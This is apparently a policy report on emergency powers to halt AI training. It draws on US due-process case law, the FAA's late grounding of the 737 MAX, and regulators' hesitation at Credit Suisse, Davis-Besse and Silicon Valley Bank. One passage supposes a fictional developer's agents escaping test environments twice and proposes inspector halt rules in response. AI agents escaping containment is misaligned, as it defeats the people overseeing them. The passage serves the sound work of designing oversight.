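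A developer would be worse off than Eldridge in one respect, because nobody can refund a lost lead over a competitor. But it would benefit greatly from a written exchange, more than Eldridge could, because a company with its own lawyers and engineers can send a detailed reply within hours.

The government can also lose at the second stage by making people wait too long for a hearing after it acts. In June 1976, a horse called Be Alert finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York and then failed a drug test. State rules presumed that the trainer, John Barchi, had drugged the horse or guarded it carelessly. He denied it, and two lie-detector tests supported his denial, but the racing authorities suspended him for 15 days.

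In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could suspend John Barchi, a harness racing trainer, before a hearing. An expert's report of a drug in his horse gave officials probable cause, and they had let Barchi tell his side during the 16 days before the suspension. But the Court found the suspension unconstitutional because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterward. The law set no deadline for the hearing and allowed another 30 days for a decision, so Barchi could easily have served the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything.

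### Inspectors' stop orders and an indicted banker

The closest case to an AI stop order concerns surface coal mining. A 1977 law required the Secretary of the Interior to stop an operation immediately if a federal inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent harm to the environment. Congress had in mind the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, when a dam of mine waste collapsed in West Virginia and killed 124 people.

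Lower courts disagreed about whether inspectors could issue such orders without a hearing. One federal judge allowed it in *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia v. Andrus* (1980), while another had found a denial of due process in *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*. The Virginia court later blocked the orders altogether. Inspectors had stopped one company three times, at considerable cost, and reviewers had overturned all three orders. The judge thought the inspectors' criteria were too subjective and wanted the Secretary to answer a company's request for relief within 24 hours instead of the five days the law allowed.

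The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981). It held that protecting public safety justified acting before a hearing, and that the law's definition of imminent danger was specific enough. The test was whether a rational person would refuse exposure to the danger for as long as the repair would take. The Court saw the three overturned orders as evidence that the review procedure worked. It also accepted the five-day wait, since nobody had shown that it harmed a company or that a faster answer was practical.

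The last of the main cases is *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). A grand jury indicted the president of a bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements, and the FDIC suspended him before a hearing. By law, a decision could take up to 90 days after he requested a hearing. All the justices who took part found that wait acceptable, mainly because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause. In a later case, the U.S. Supreme Court let a state suspend a public employee without pay before any hearing.

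An AI inspector has no grand jury to rely on, so the agency would need other evidence that an order was not one official's guess, such as the company's own logs or confirmation by a test laboratory that did not report to the inspector.

### The hearing that has to follow

The cases set no single deadline for the later hearing. In *Mallen*, the Court considered how much the delay hurt the person, why the government needed it, and how likely the first decision was to be wrong. A developer whose rivals release new models every few months would suffer more from a 90-day delay than most companies, and an AI agency would usually have weaker evidence than an indictment. A court might therefore not allow the agency 90 days.

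Officials also need a standard that limits their discretion. The first version of the law in *Mallen* let regulators suspend any indicted banker they chose, with no hearing before or after. A court found that unconstitutional in 1976, and Congress responded by adding a hearing and a test of whether the person's continued service might threaten depositors or public confidence. That test is loose, but it gave the banker something to contest. An AI law that let an official act whenever it was "in the national interest" would give a developer almost nothing to contest.

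Finally, the reviewer must be able to reverse the order, and must sometimes do so. The justices in *Hodel* wrote that a pattern of arbitrary orders could lead to a different ruling. An agency should therefore publish how many orders it issues and how many of them reviewers reverse. A company could argue that the review was a formality if reviewers reversed none of 30 orders, while 25 reversals would suggest that the inspectors were careless.

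### Two rulings about Anthropic in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has produced the most relevant recent rulings, although it concerned government purchasing, not an emergency. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced on social media that he would exclude it as a supply-chain risk. He signed the formal determination four days after the announcement.

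A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in August and permanently blocked the measures at issue, which reached well beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. *supply chain risk* (Gellis and Masnick, 2026), a collection of Techdirt blog posts, quotes the judge's finding that the government had denied Anthropic the process it was due beforehand. The judge also doubted the claimed danger, because Hegseth had raised the possibility of using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. An AI agency that has time to negotiate with a company and threaten it will struggle to explain why it had no time to send a notice and read the reply.

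The government then won a related case under a different statute when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label on 25 September by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the exclusion was caused by the company's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the statute did not authorise the measure. CCIA, a technology trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

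The Washington ruling did not automatically cancel the California one, and an appeal of the California ruling would go to a different court. The two rulings make it hard to predict how judges would treat a claim that an AI safety order was really a punishment. Written reasons dated before any public attack on the company would help the government in either court.

### Four orders against an AI developer

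No court has applied these cases to an order halting an AI training run. The table gives a reasonable guess at how four orders would fare if officials issued them without a prior hearing, assuming that a statute authorises each one and that the company can go to court afterwards.

| Order | Cost to the company if the order is a mistake | Likely result | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
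| Delay of a release | Late sales and perhaps a lost lead | Stands if the delay is short | Officials had the test results for weeks and never asked for the company's reply |
| Recall of a deployed model | Existing sales and customers' trust | Uncertain | Limiting the recall to the dangerous ability would help; withholding the evidence would hurt |
| 72-hour training halt | About $17 million for the fictional developer | Stands | The official had only a general suspicion |
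| Indefinite training halt | No fixed limit | Falls | A hearing within days, and an end date unless officials prove their case |

Delaying a release has another advantage if the law already requires approval, because a company that has never had permission to release a model has a weaker claim to have lost something than one whose permission officials take away. Without a licensing law, the company is already free to release its model, so a ban would interrupt that freedom. Even then, officials often know the planned release date well in advance and can ask the company for a written reply before acting. They would have a better reason to act without waiting for a reply if the company unexpectedly planned to publish the weights the next day.

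The recall is the hardest case to judge. The June directive came with no published evidence and no end date, and a court able to weigh the *Mathews* factors might well have rejected it. An order limited to cybersecurity requests would have been closer to seizing the barrels of poultry and leaving the rest of the warehouse open. But if nobody could separate the dangerous ability from the rest of the model, and attackers were already using that ability, a court could also uphold a full recall.

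The best objection to the 72-hour halt comes from *Barchi*. Such an order would nearly always expire before a full hearing, so the company would suffer its full effect before officials proved anything. The government could answer that the halt is a precaution and not a penalty, that it does less damage than the longer orders in *Hodel*, and that the company keeps its checkpoints. The government probably has the better argument. The halt would be even more likely to survive a challenge if the company could ask a judge for relief within 24 hours and later get a ruling on whether the halt was justified, with compensation if it was baseless.

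Rough arithmetic shows why the length of a halt matters so much. Suppose that 30% of halts are mistakes, that a prior hearing would prevent two-thirds of those, and that the hearing would take a week. Suppose also that waiting a week carries a 0.1% chance, averaged over all such cases, of a $5 billion disaster. Waiting then has an expected cost of $5 million. At $5.8 million a day, a 72-hour halt costs $17.4 million, so a prior hearing would save an average of $3.5 million, less than the expected cost of waiting. For a 90-day halt, the hearing would save an average of about $104 million, far more than that cost. Judges do not calculate like this, and the inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the *Mathews* factors reflect the same trade-off.

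An open-ended order can be valid. A mine inspector's withdrawal order also lasts until the danger has gone, but the company can get a prompt hearing and usually knows what to repair. An AI developer under an indefinite halt might not know when a judge would hear its case or what would satisfy the agency. The order would be much more likely to be upheld if officials had to prove their case within about two weeks and name the fault that the company must correct.

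California's proposal to separate ordinary corrective orders from emergency shutdown orders fits these cases well, because only the emergency orders would take effect before the company could contest them.

### Penalties and the right to a jury

A company can also challenge the fines that enforce an order. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that he had a right to a jury in federal court, because the fine was a punishment and the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

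A training halt is meant to prevent harm, so *Jarkesy* should not bar it. The AI Kill Switch Act's fine of up to $20 million a day is more open to challenge. A developer could argue that a sum that large is plainly a punishment and that only a jury can decide whether it owes the money. The government could reply that ignoring a federal safety order resembles no common-law claim, and that *Jarkesy* did not overrule the Court's 1977 decision allowing agencies to impose workplace safety penalties. Congress can avoid the argument by requiring the government to sue for the fine in federal court. This jury right does not bind the states, so California faces less legal risk.

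### Who decides what the statute means

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) was a dispute over who pays for on-site inspectors. A federal agency wanted herring boats to carry observers and pay for them, at up to $710 a day, and the boats' owners argued that the statute did not allow the charge. The Supreme Court used the case to end a 40-year-old rule under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means.

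When a law was vague, a judge would decide what it meant, rather than the AI agency. A judge would decide, for example, whether the AI Kill Switch Act reached pretraining. Developers would say that interpreting laws is the courts' job, and that an agency should not be able to enlarge its own powers. The agency's best answer is that judges know little about training runs, and that technical terms will be out of date within a year. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term within limits, and the Supreme Court said it would respect that choice. A statute should therefore name pretraining, reinforcement learning and internal use, and let the agency update the technical thresholds by regulation.

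### Whether releasing a model is speech

A developer might also argue that a model is speech and that banning its release is a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. In the 1990s, researchers who wanted to publish encryption programs used this argument against export controls. A federal appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

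The free-speech argument is strongest for a company that wants to publish its weights, which researchers study and build on. The government would answer that a reader can learn very little from billions of numbers, and that it wants to stop what the model does, not what anybody says with it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court did so because the law served a security purpose unrelated to any particular message.

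A court would probably accept a narrow ban on releasing a model that helps people make weapons, and reject a ban aimed at a model's political opinions. A company would have the weakest speech claim against a training halt, because it is not yet communicating with anyone.

### Claims for compensation

The Constitution also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A rule that restricts the use of property can count as a taking. To decide whether it does, judges consider its economic effect, whether it upset investors' reasonable expectations, and the kind of action the government took. In *Hodel*, the Supreme Court rejected the coal companies' claim partly because the mining law still left them with useful land.

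A developer's best argument would be that it spent billions on chips when no law limited training, and that an indefinite halt made the investment worthless. The government could reply that the chips can still serve customers and that the company should have expected some safety regulation. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, though it suggested that judges should be sceptical of bans longer than a year. A halt of a few days is therefore very unlikely to be a taking. If a longer halt were one, the developer would usually receive money rather than permission to resume training.

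A separate question is whether stationing an inspector in a company's building takes its property. The Court ruled in 2021 that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto it, but added that ordinary health and safety inspections are generally not takings. A continuous presence goes further than those inspections, so making it a condition of a licence would be prudent.

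### Drafting a summary order that survives

The short list of observable events suggested for on-site inspectors would also suit a summary order, because a judge can check whether one of them happened. A broader standard, such as "a serious risk to the public", might be upheld, given how loose a standard the Court has accepted for banks, but it would encourage companies to challenge every order.

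The inspector should write down which event occurred, what the evidence is and why a milder order would not work. In a real emergency, the order can come first by telephone, with the written reasons a few hours later. Reasons written weeks later for a lawsuit will persuade fewer judges.

Automatic expiry limits the harm from a mistake and forces someone to look at the evidence again. The law also has to stop an agency from issuing a new 72-hour order every three days, so a second order on the same facts should need a judge's approval.

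The review body is the hardest part, because some evidence will be secret. It might include an intelligence report about a foreign attack, or jailbreak instructions that would be dangerous to publish. A 2014 case gives a useful minimum for what a company should be allowed to see. The President had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but no right to see the classified evidence.

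The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court gives Congress an existing model for judges who work quickly with secrets. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply to the court within seven days. Critics complain that the court usually hears only the government's side. An AI panel should therefore include lawyers for the company who have security clearances, and technical advisers who work for neither side.

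For the fictional developer, the procedure could run like this:

| Time after the order | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| At once | The inspector names the listed event and the work that must stop |
| 6 hours | The company receives written reasons and the relevant logs, and its cleared lawyers receive the secret evidence |
| 24 hours | A judge on call hears any request to lift or narrow the order |
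| 72 hours | The order expires unless the judge extends it, for up to 14 days |
| Day 17 | The panel must have held a full hearing, with the agency carrying the burden of proof, or the order lapses |

The agency would have to pay for the advisers even in years when it issued no orders. The judge should be able to extend a narrow restriction, such as a ban on an agent's access to the weights, for a few days after the rest of an order lapses.

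## The FAA's delayed grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

An agency can have the legal power to act in an emergency and still act too late. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, can ground an aircraft immediately and without a hearing. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the model's second fatal crash in less than five months. It was the last major aviation regulator to do so, according to NBC San Diego. FAA officials waited because they wanted better data, not because a court or statute prevented them from acting sooner.

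### The first crash and the warning to pilots

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots had been trying to counter software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when sensor data showed it was too high. MCAS relied on only one sensor, which was giving false readings. The software activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, according to the House Transportation Committee's investigation.

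Most MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed, because the FAA had let Boeing leave it out of their manuals. The FAA's engineers also knew little about it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that these engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail after the crash (Insurance Journal, 2020). Before that, the FAA had delegated final approval of the system to Boeing.

On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to the aircraft's operators. It warned that a false sensor reading could make the aircraft pitch down repeatedly, and told crews to follow an existing procedure if this happened. The directive mentioned neither MCAS nor Lion Air. The FAA had already decided that Boeing would have to redesign the software, but it relied on pilots to handle the fault until then.

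### How the FAA estimated 15 more crashes

On 3 December, FAA staff calculated what would happen if Boeing never fixed the software. They used the agency's standard method for estimating risk after an accident, and made these assumptions:

- The fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft over a lifetime of 30 years.
- When MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down, one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly.
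- A crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

The result was more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths, even with the November directive in force.

The immediate case for grounding was weaker than the figure of 15 crashes suggests, because the FAA expected a fix by July 2019, when the fleet would still be small. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they fly 144,000 aircraft-years in total, so 15 crashes amount to one every 9,600 aircraft-years. An average of 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would fly about 233 aircraft-years. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash in that time was therefore about 2.4%.

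According to the FAA's written answers in a House Transportation Committee hearing record (2020), a review board considered the analysis at three meetings between November and February, with a Boeing safety engineer observing. On 13 February, an FAA manager and Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX signed a schedule that set a deadline for the correction. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

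The assumption about pilots was weak. If half of all crews failed, instead of one in 100, the same arithmetic would predict 1.2 crashes before July. The FAA had little data on how ordinary pilots react to such failures. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic", but the House investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The FAA had agreed to simulator sessions with Boeing to evaluate MCAS training, but scheduled them for 13 March, which turned out to be the day of the grounding.

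The estimate also seems not to have been shared widely within the agency. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told House investigators that he did not know its details. In February, he and his colleagues had told two congressional leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". The FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known about the estimate.

### From 10 to 13 March 2019

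| Date | What happened | The FAA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashes six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board | Sends staff to support the investigation |
| Monday 11 March | The FAA receives preliminary flight data but struggles to interpret it | Tells foreign regulators that it has no data that would justify action |
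| Tuesday 12 March | By now, China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and Singapore have all grounded the aircraft | Announces at 6:10 p.m. that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
| Wednesday 13 March | By now, Canada and the European Union have acted too; Boeing shows the FAA new evidence in the morning | Grounds the aircraft at 3 p.m. |

The first piece of new evidence was refined satellite data on the Ethiopian flight. Boeing laid the flight's track over Lion Air's to show how similar they were. The second piece was a part that investigators found at the crash site, which showed that the flaps, wing panels that pilots extend for take-off, were retracted. MCAS works only when the flaps are retracted. Earlier information about the aircraft's configuration had suggested that MCAS might not be involved, so the part removed a serious reason to doubt that it was.

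Bahrami told investigators that he went straight to the office of Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, and said they had to ground the fleet. Boeing also said it had recommended a grounding that day, according to Business Jet Traveler. President Trump announced the decision himself (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*).

### What the order required

Elwell acted under 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), which lets the head of the FAA issue immediate orders after determining that an aviation safety emergency requires them. The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), allowed aircraft already in the air to land but not to take off again. Airlines could get permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair. An airline that disobeyed could lose its certificate, and anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60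 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

Elwell found only that the similarities between the two crashes warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause", not that they had the same cause or that MCAS had caused the second. The statute required no more than that, so the FAA had been holding itself to a higher standard of evidence than the law did. On 10 March, however, it had much less evidence that a shared cause was even possible than it had three days later.

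The FAA called the grounding temporary, but the order had no expiry date and lasted 20 months, partly because engineers kept finding other faults. In January 2020, for example, the flight control computers on a test aircraft failed to start up properly with the new software. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) replaced the general ban with a directive that required specific corrections before each existing US aircraft could fly. Airlines also had to train their pilots.

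### What the official inquiries found

The House committee concluded that the FAA and Boeing gambled with public safety after the first crash and were too quick to blame the pilots. It criticized the FAA's certification process just as severely. In a draft review in February 2019, FAA staff had found that Boeing complied with the rules on MCAS, so an aircraft that met the rules could evidently still be unsafe.

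In 2023, the inspector general reported that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the MAX soon after the second crash, because the accidents looked similar to them. One engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An FAA official said the analysis suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days if nothing changed.

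The engineer never finished the document, and managers never formally reviewed it, because the detailed flight data was missing. Officials were waiting for the same data before deciding whether to ground the aircraft, and American airlines kept flying it in the meantime.

News reports described the delay differently. Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* presented it as managers overruling their staff. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* emphasised that managers were waiting for evidence they could interpret. Both accounts are fair. Managers had a recommendation to ground the aircraft and chose to wait, and the inspector general found that waiting was consistent with the agency's usual process, which he called outdated.

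The inspector general made seven recommendations, which HSToday lists, including that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as whether to ground a fleet. The FAA accepted them all, but disputes about its risk method have continued. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes a 2026 finding about a different MAX fault, which had filled two aircraft with smoke. The FAA's accident investigators wanted an interim change to take-off procedures and warned that the risk method "may not be conservative enough". The review board declined, and the inspector general found that it had not addressed all the investigators' concerns. The board's side reasonably argued that new procedures could overload pilots and create other dangers.

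### The FAA's defence

The FAA says it bases its decisions on data. Stephen Dickson, who became its head later in 2019, told Congress that officials had thought the November directive was enough, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). The agency also argued that its risk analysis was only one of several tools, and that work on a redesign had begun before staff completed the analysis. On 12 March, Elwell pointed out that no foreign regulator had given the FAA data that would justify a grounding.

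Needless groundings strand passengers and lead some people to drive instead, which is more dangerous than flying. An agency that grounded aircraft on every suspicion would also find it harder to convince airlines that an emergency was real. In the first days after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA also had some evidence that pointed away from MCAS.

The FAA already knew the aircraft had a dangerous fault. Dickson testified that officials had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash, but he later acknowledged in writing that they had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS's response to it. On 10 March, the FAA did not know whether the same fault had caused a second fatal crash. But two aircraft of the same new model had crashed within minutes of take-off, and Boeing had not yet delivered the fix. In that situation, not knowing the cause was a reason to ground the aircraft until it was known.

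The FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying through the winter mattered more than its much-criticized three-day delay after the second crash. The 157 people on the Ethiopian flight died while the FAA was waiting for the redesign, but no MAX crashed during the three-day delay.

### How the burden of proof decided the outcome

A rough calculation helps separate the two decisions. Suppose a crash costs $5 billion, counting lives, lawsuits and lost trust in flying, and grounding costs $50,000 per aircraft per day. At the time of the second crash, US airlines had 74 of the world's 387 MAX aircraft, so their share of a 25% crash risk would be about 4.8%.

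| Decision | Expected crashes if the aircraft keep flying | Expected cost of those crashes | Cost of grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018: ground the world's fleet for seven months, if one crew in 100 fails | 0.024 | $120 million | $4.3 billion |
| The same, if one crew in two fails | 1.2 | $6.1 billion | $4.3 billion |
| March 2019: ground the US fleet for 60 days, using the engineer's estimate | 0.048 | $240 million | $220 million |

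Grounding the fleet in December looks far too expensive under the FAA's assumption about pilots. It becomes worthwhile only if more than about a third of crews would fail. The decision therefore depended almost entirely on the crew failure rate, which nobody had properly tested.

In March, the costs of grounding the plane and continuing to fly it are nearly equal, so small changes in the assumptions change which is lower. If a crash costs only $1.6 billion, roughly the value of 157 lives at $10 million each, continuing to fly looks cheaper. If the engineer's risk estimate was too low by half, grounding is clearly better. That estimate was far above what the FAA's own risk guidelines allow, which are much stricter than this calculation, but it was preliminary.

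The evidence was so weak that the outcome depended on what officials did when unsure. The FAA's rule was to let the aircraft fly until data showed a problem, so it waited. Foreign regulators, with no better data, grounded the aircraft until somebody could show that it was safe. Their decision was easier in some ways, because most of their countries had no manufacturer like Boeing.

An agency that must prove danger before it stops anything will usually act later than regulators that don't need such proof. The 737 MAX case alone cannot establish this as a general rule, and the FAA has sometimes acted sooner. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) noted that the FAA had grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after battery fires that killed nobody.

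The FAA acted quickly again after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 climbing out of Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024. Nobody was seriously injured. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. Later that month, it approved an inspection that each aircraft had to pass before returning to service.

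Officials may have learned from 2019, but this was also an easier case. The hole in the aircraft clearly showed which part had failed, and mechanics could check that part on other aircraft. A fault in an AI model will usually be more like MCAS, because it may appear only in unusual conditions and investigators may need weeks to understand it.

### Rules for an AI agency

Suppose agents at the fictional developer escape from a test environment, and the company blames a badly configured server. Four months later, agents escape from another test. If the inspector had to prove that the two failures shared a cause, studying the logs would take days while similar tests continued. The law could instead let the inspector halt those tests for 48 hours after a second failure of the same kind of safeguard within six months. To resume sooner, the company would have to show that the failures were unrelated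 or that it had fixed the fault.

A 48-hour halt would have suited the MAX. If an FAA engineer had been able to order one on the morning of 11 March, it would have expired on the morning of 13 March, about when Boeing presented its evidence. Elwell could then have extended the grounding.

Two incidents can look alike by chance, so the halt should cover only the tests involved. To extend it beyond the 48 hours, the agency would need the stronger evidence suggested earlier for longer halts.

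When technical staff recommend a halt in writing, a senior official should have to accept or reject it within 24 hours and give reasons. The official could still decide to wait, but could not just set aside an unfinished analysis until the missing data arrived. The written record would also help a later inquiry establish who knew what.

An inspector should also test any assumption that people will catch a failure in time. For example, before relying on OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking critical alarms, an inspector could stage 50 alarms at different hours, including at night, and measure how often staff meet the limit. If staff missed it in 10 of the 50, the agency should not assume a failure rate of one in 100 when it estimates risk.

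Besides being on site, an AI inspector would need to understand how the safeguards work and have specialists to call about anything they don't understand. The FAA told Congress in 2020 that its inspectors were on Boeing's factory floor every day, but someone watching workers assemble an aircraft is unlikely to discover a flaw in its software.

Other governments would also find it harder to make up for a US agency's delay in acting on AI. By the time the FAA grounded the MAX, dozens of countries had banned it from their airspace, which protected their own passengers. A foreign government could take an American AI model off its market, but that would not stop the developer from training or using it in the United States.

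## Why regulators who see a problem hold back

The FAA delayed acting on the 737 MAX, and regulators of banks and nuclear plants have also found serious faults, prepared strong measures and then not used them. Their reasons differ, so a remedy for one kind of hesitation may not help with another.

### A severe power with little beneath it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the theory behind the ladder of powers in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), where they drew it as a pyramid. Officials start at the base by persuading the company. If it refuses to cooperate, they move up to warning, then fining, then prosecuting it, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. They move back down when it cooperates. Officials do most of their work near the base because companies know they could lose their licences if they keep refusing.

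A company can ignore warnings from an agency that has no severe powers. It can also ignore one that has only severe powers, because nobody expects officials to close a bank over a late report. The US government was in roughly the second position when it suspended Fable 5 in June 2026.

Studies support parts of the theory. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that one additional fine against an American pulp and paper mill cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, so other mills evidently took notice. But when Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker (2009) tested the full theory on Australian businesses that had faced competition investigations, they found only modest and partial support. The claim that penalties must be credible seems safer to rely on than the claim that officials should climb the pyramid one step at a time.

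Credit Suisse, once Switzerland's second-largest bank, shows what can happen when the middle of the pyramid is weak. The bank had spied on its own executives, sold clients $10 billion of funds tied to the failed lender Greensill, and lost about $5.5 billion when the investment firm Archegos collapsed. Between 2018 and 2022, staff from its regulator, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank. They recorded 382 points that needed correction and classed 113 of them as high or critical risks. FINMA also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank from 2012 onwards and made it hold extra capital. Customers still withdrew more than 100 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022, and in March 2023 the authorities arranged a sale to UBS over a weekend.

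Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that FINMA never used its most severe power, withdrawing the bank's licence. It also did not carry out the formal restructuring it had prepared. Either step could have set off the panic that FINMA was trying to prevent. FINMA also cannot impose the less severe penalty of a fine. In December 2023 it asked for that power, for a law making named senior managers responsible for each part of a bank, and for more freedom to publish its enforcement cases.

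Those requests are reasonable, but a lack of powers does not fully explain what happened. FINMA could already bar individual managers from the industry for up to five years and confiscate illegal profits. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 mainly blamed the bank's own leaders but also criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements in 2017. American regulators had the power to fine Silicon Valley Bank, but this did not make them act any faster.

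### Costs that everyone can see

In early 2001, engineers at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found cracks in metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. If a crack ran far enough round a tube, the pressure could blow the tube out and let cooling water escape. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most at risk to check for cracks by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

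NRC staff drafted a shutdown order in November but never issued it. Instead, the NRC and FirstEnergy agreed on a 16 February shutdown, 47 days after the NRC's date and about six weeks before the company's. FirstEnergy agreed to some precautions in the meantime, such as running the reactor slightly cooler.

In March, workers repairing the lid found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding in the reactor's pressure. The plant stayed shut for two years.

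Officials could easily see what an earlier shutdown would cost, but if it prevented an accident, nobody could prove it. At an assumed $30 per megawatt-hour, 47 days of output from a 900-megawatt plant is worth about $30 million, and FirstEnergy would have known whom to blame for the loss.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy expense. He also found that the agency had come to expect nearly absolute proof of danger, although the proper test was whether it still had reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman disagreed, saying staff had judged the risk of a few more weeks to be small. He had a point, because the staff were considering the risk of cracks and did not know about the hole. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections, and later paid $28 million to avoid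 prosecution. But the NRC's resident inspectors had known about acid deposits on the lid and had not recognised what they meant.

Voters make this problem worse. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded politicians for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. They also estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

An official who fears blame is usually safest letting the existing situation continue, which does not always favour the company. Drug regulators have good reason to be cautious about approving new drugs, because a drug that kills patients has identifiable victims. Karen Petrou argued about the Wells Fargo cap that bank regulators have reason to leave an old order in place. For an AI agency without a licensing law, the safest course would be to let the training run finish.

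### Waiting for agreement and more evidence

At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors wanted to act but ran out of time. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 by taking large, mostly uninsured deposits from technology companies. It put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

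It had 31 open findings by then, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its internal review. Of those, 15 had been open for more than a year and 12 were the urgent kind.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The bank had weak controls over its technology | Told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding, then dropped the idea |
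| November 2021 | It had six basic failings in how it managed its cash needs | Issued six findings, but put off lowering its rating |
| May 2022 | Its board, risk management and internal audit were all inadequate | Issued three urgent findings |
| From July 2022 | It was repeatedly failing its own cash stress tests | Treated the shortfall as "operational" and issued no finding |
| August 2022 | Its governance was deficient | Lowered its ratings for the first time since at least 2017, and worked on a new memorandum |
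| November 2022 | Its interest-rate models were unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| March 2023 | Depositors were leaving | Still had the memorandum in draft |

This memorandum of understanding took more than seven months to draft, even though such memoranda do not bind a bank. The Federal Reserve reported that supervisors in San Francisco, supervisors and lawyers in Washington, and California's state regulator all took part. They also paused to consider whether to include results from examinations that had not yet taken place.

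San Francisco's supervisors had the authority to change the bank's rating, but in practice they sought agreement from Washington. The staff in Washington also graded San Francisco's work, which gave the supervisors a reason to defer to them. In 2022, the Washington staff rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong".

The supervisors also kept raising the amount of evidence they thought they needed. In late 2021, they considered rating the bank's governance deficient but decided they lacked support for it, partly because colleagues had called the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. Staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to prove more before acting. This was not a written policy. The supervisors dropped the 2021 memorandum because they believed policymakers at the time would not pursue it.

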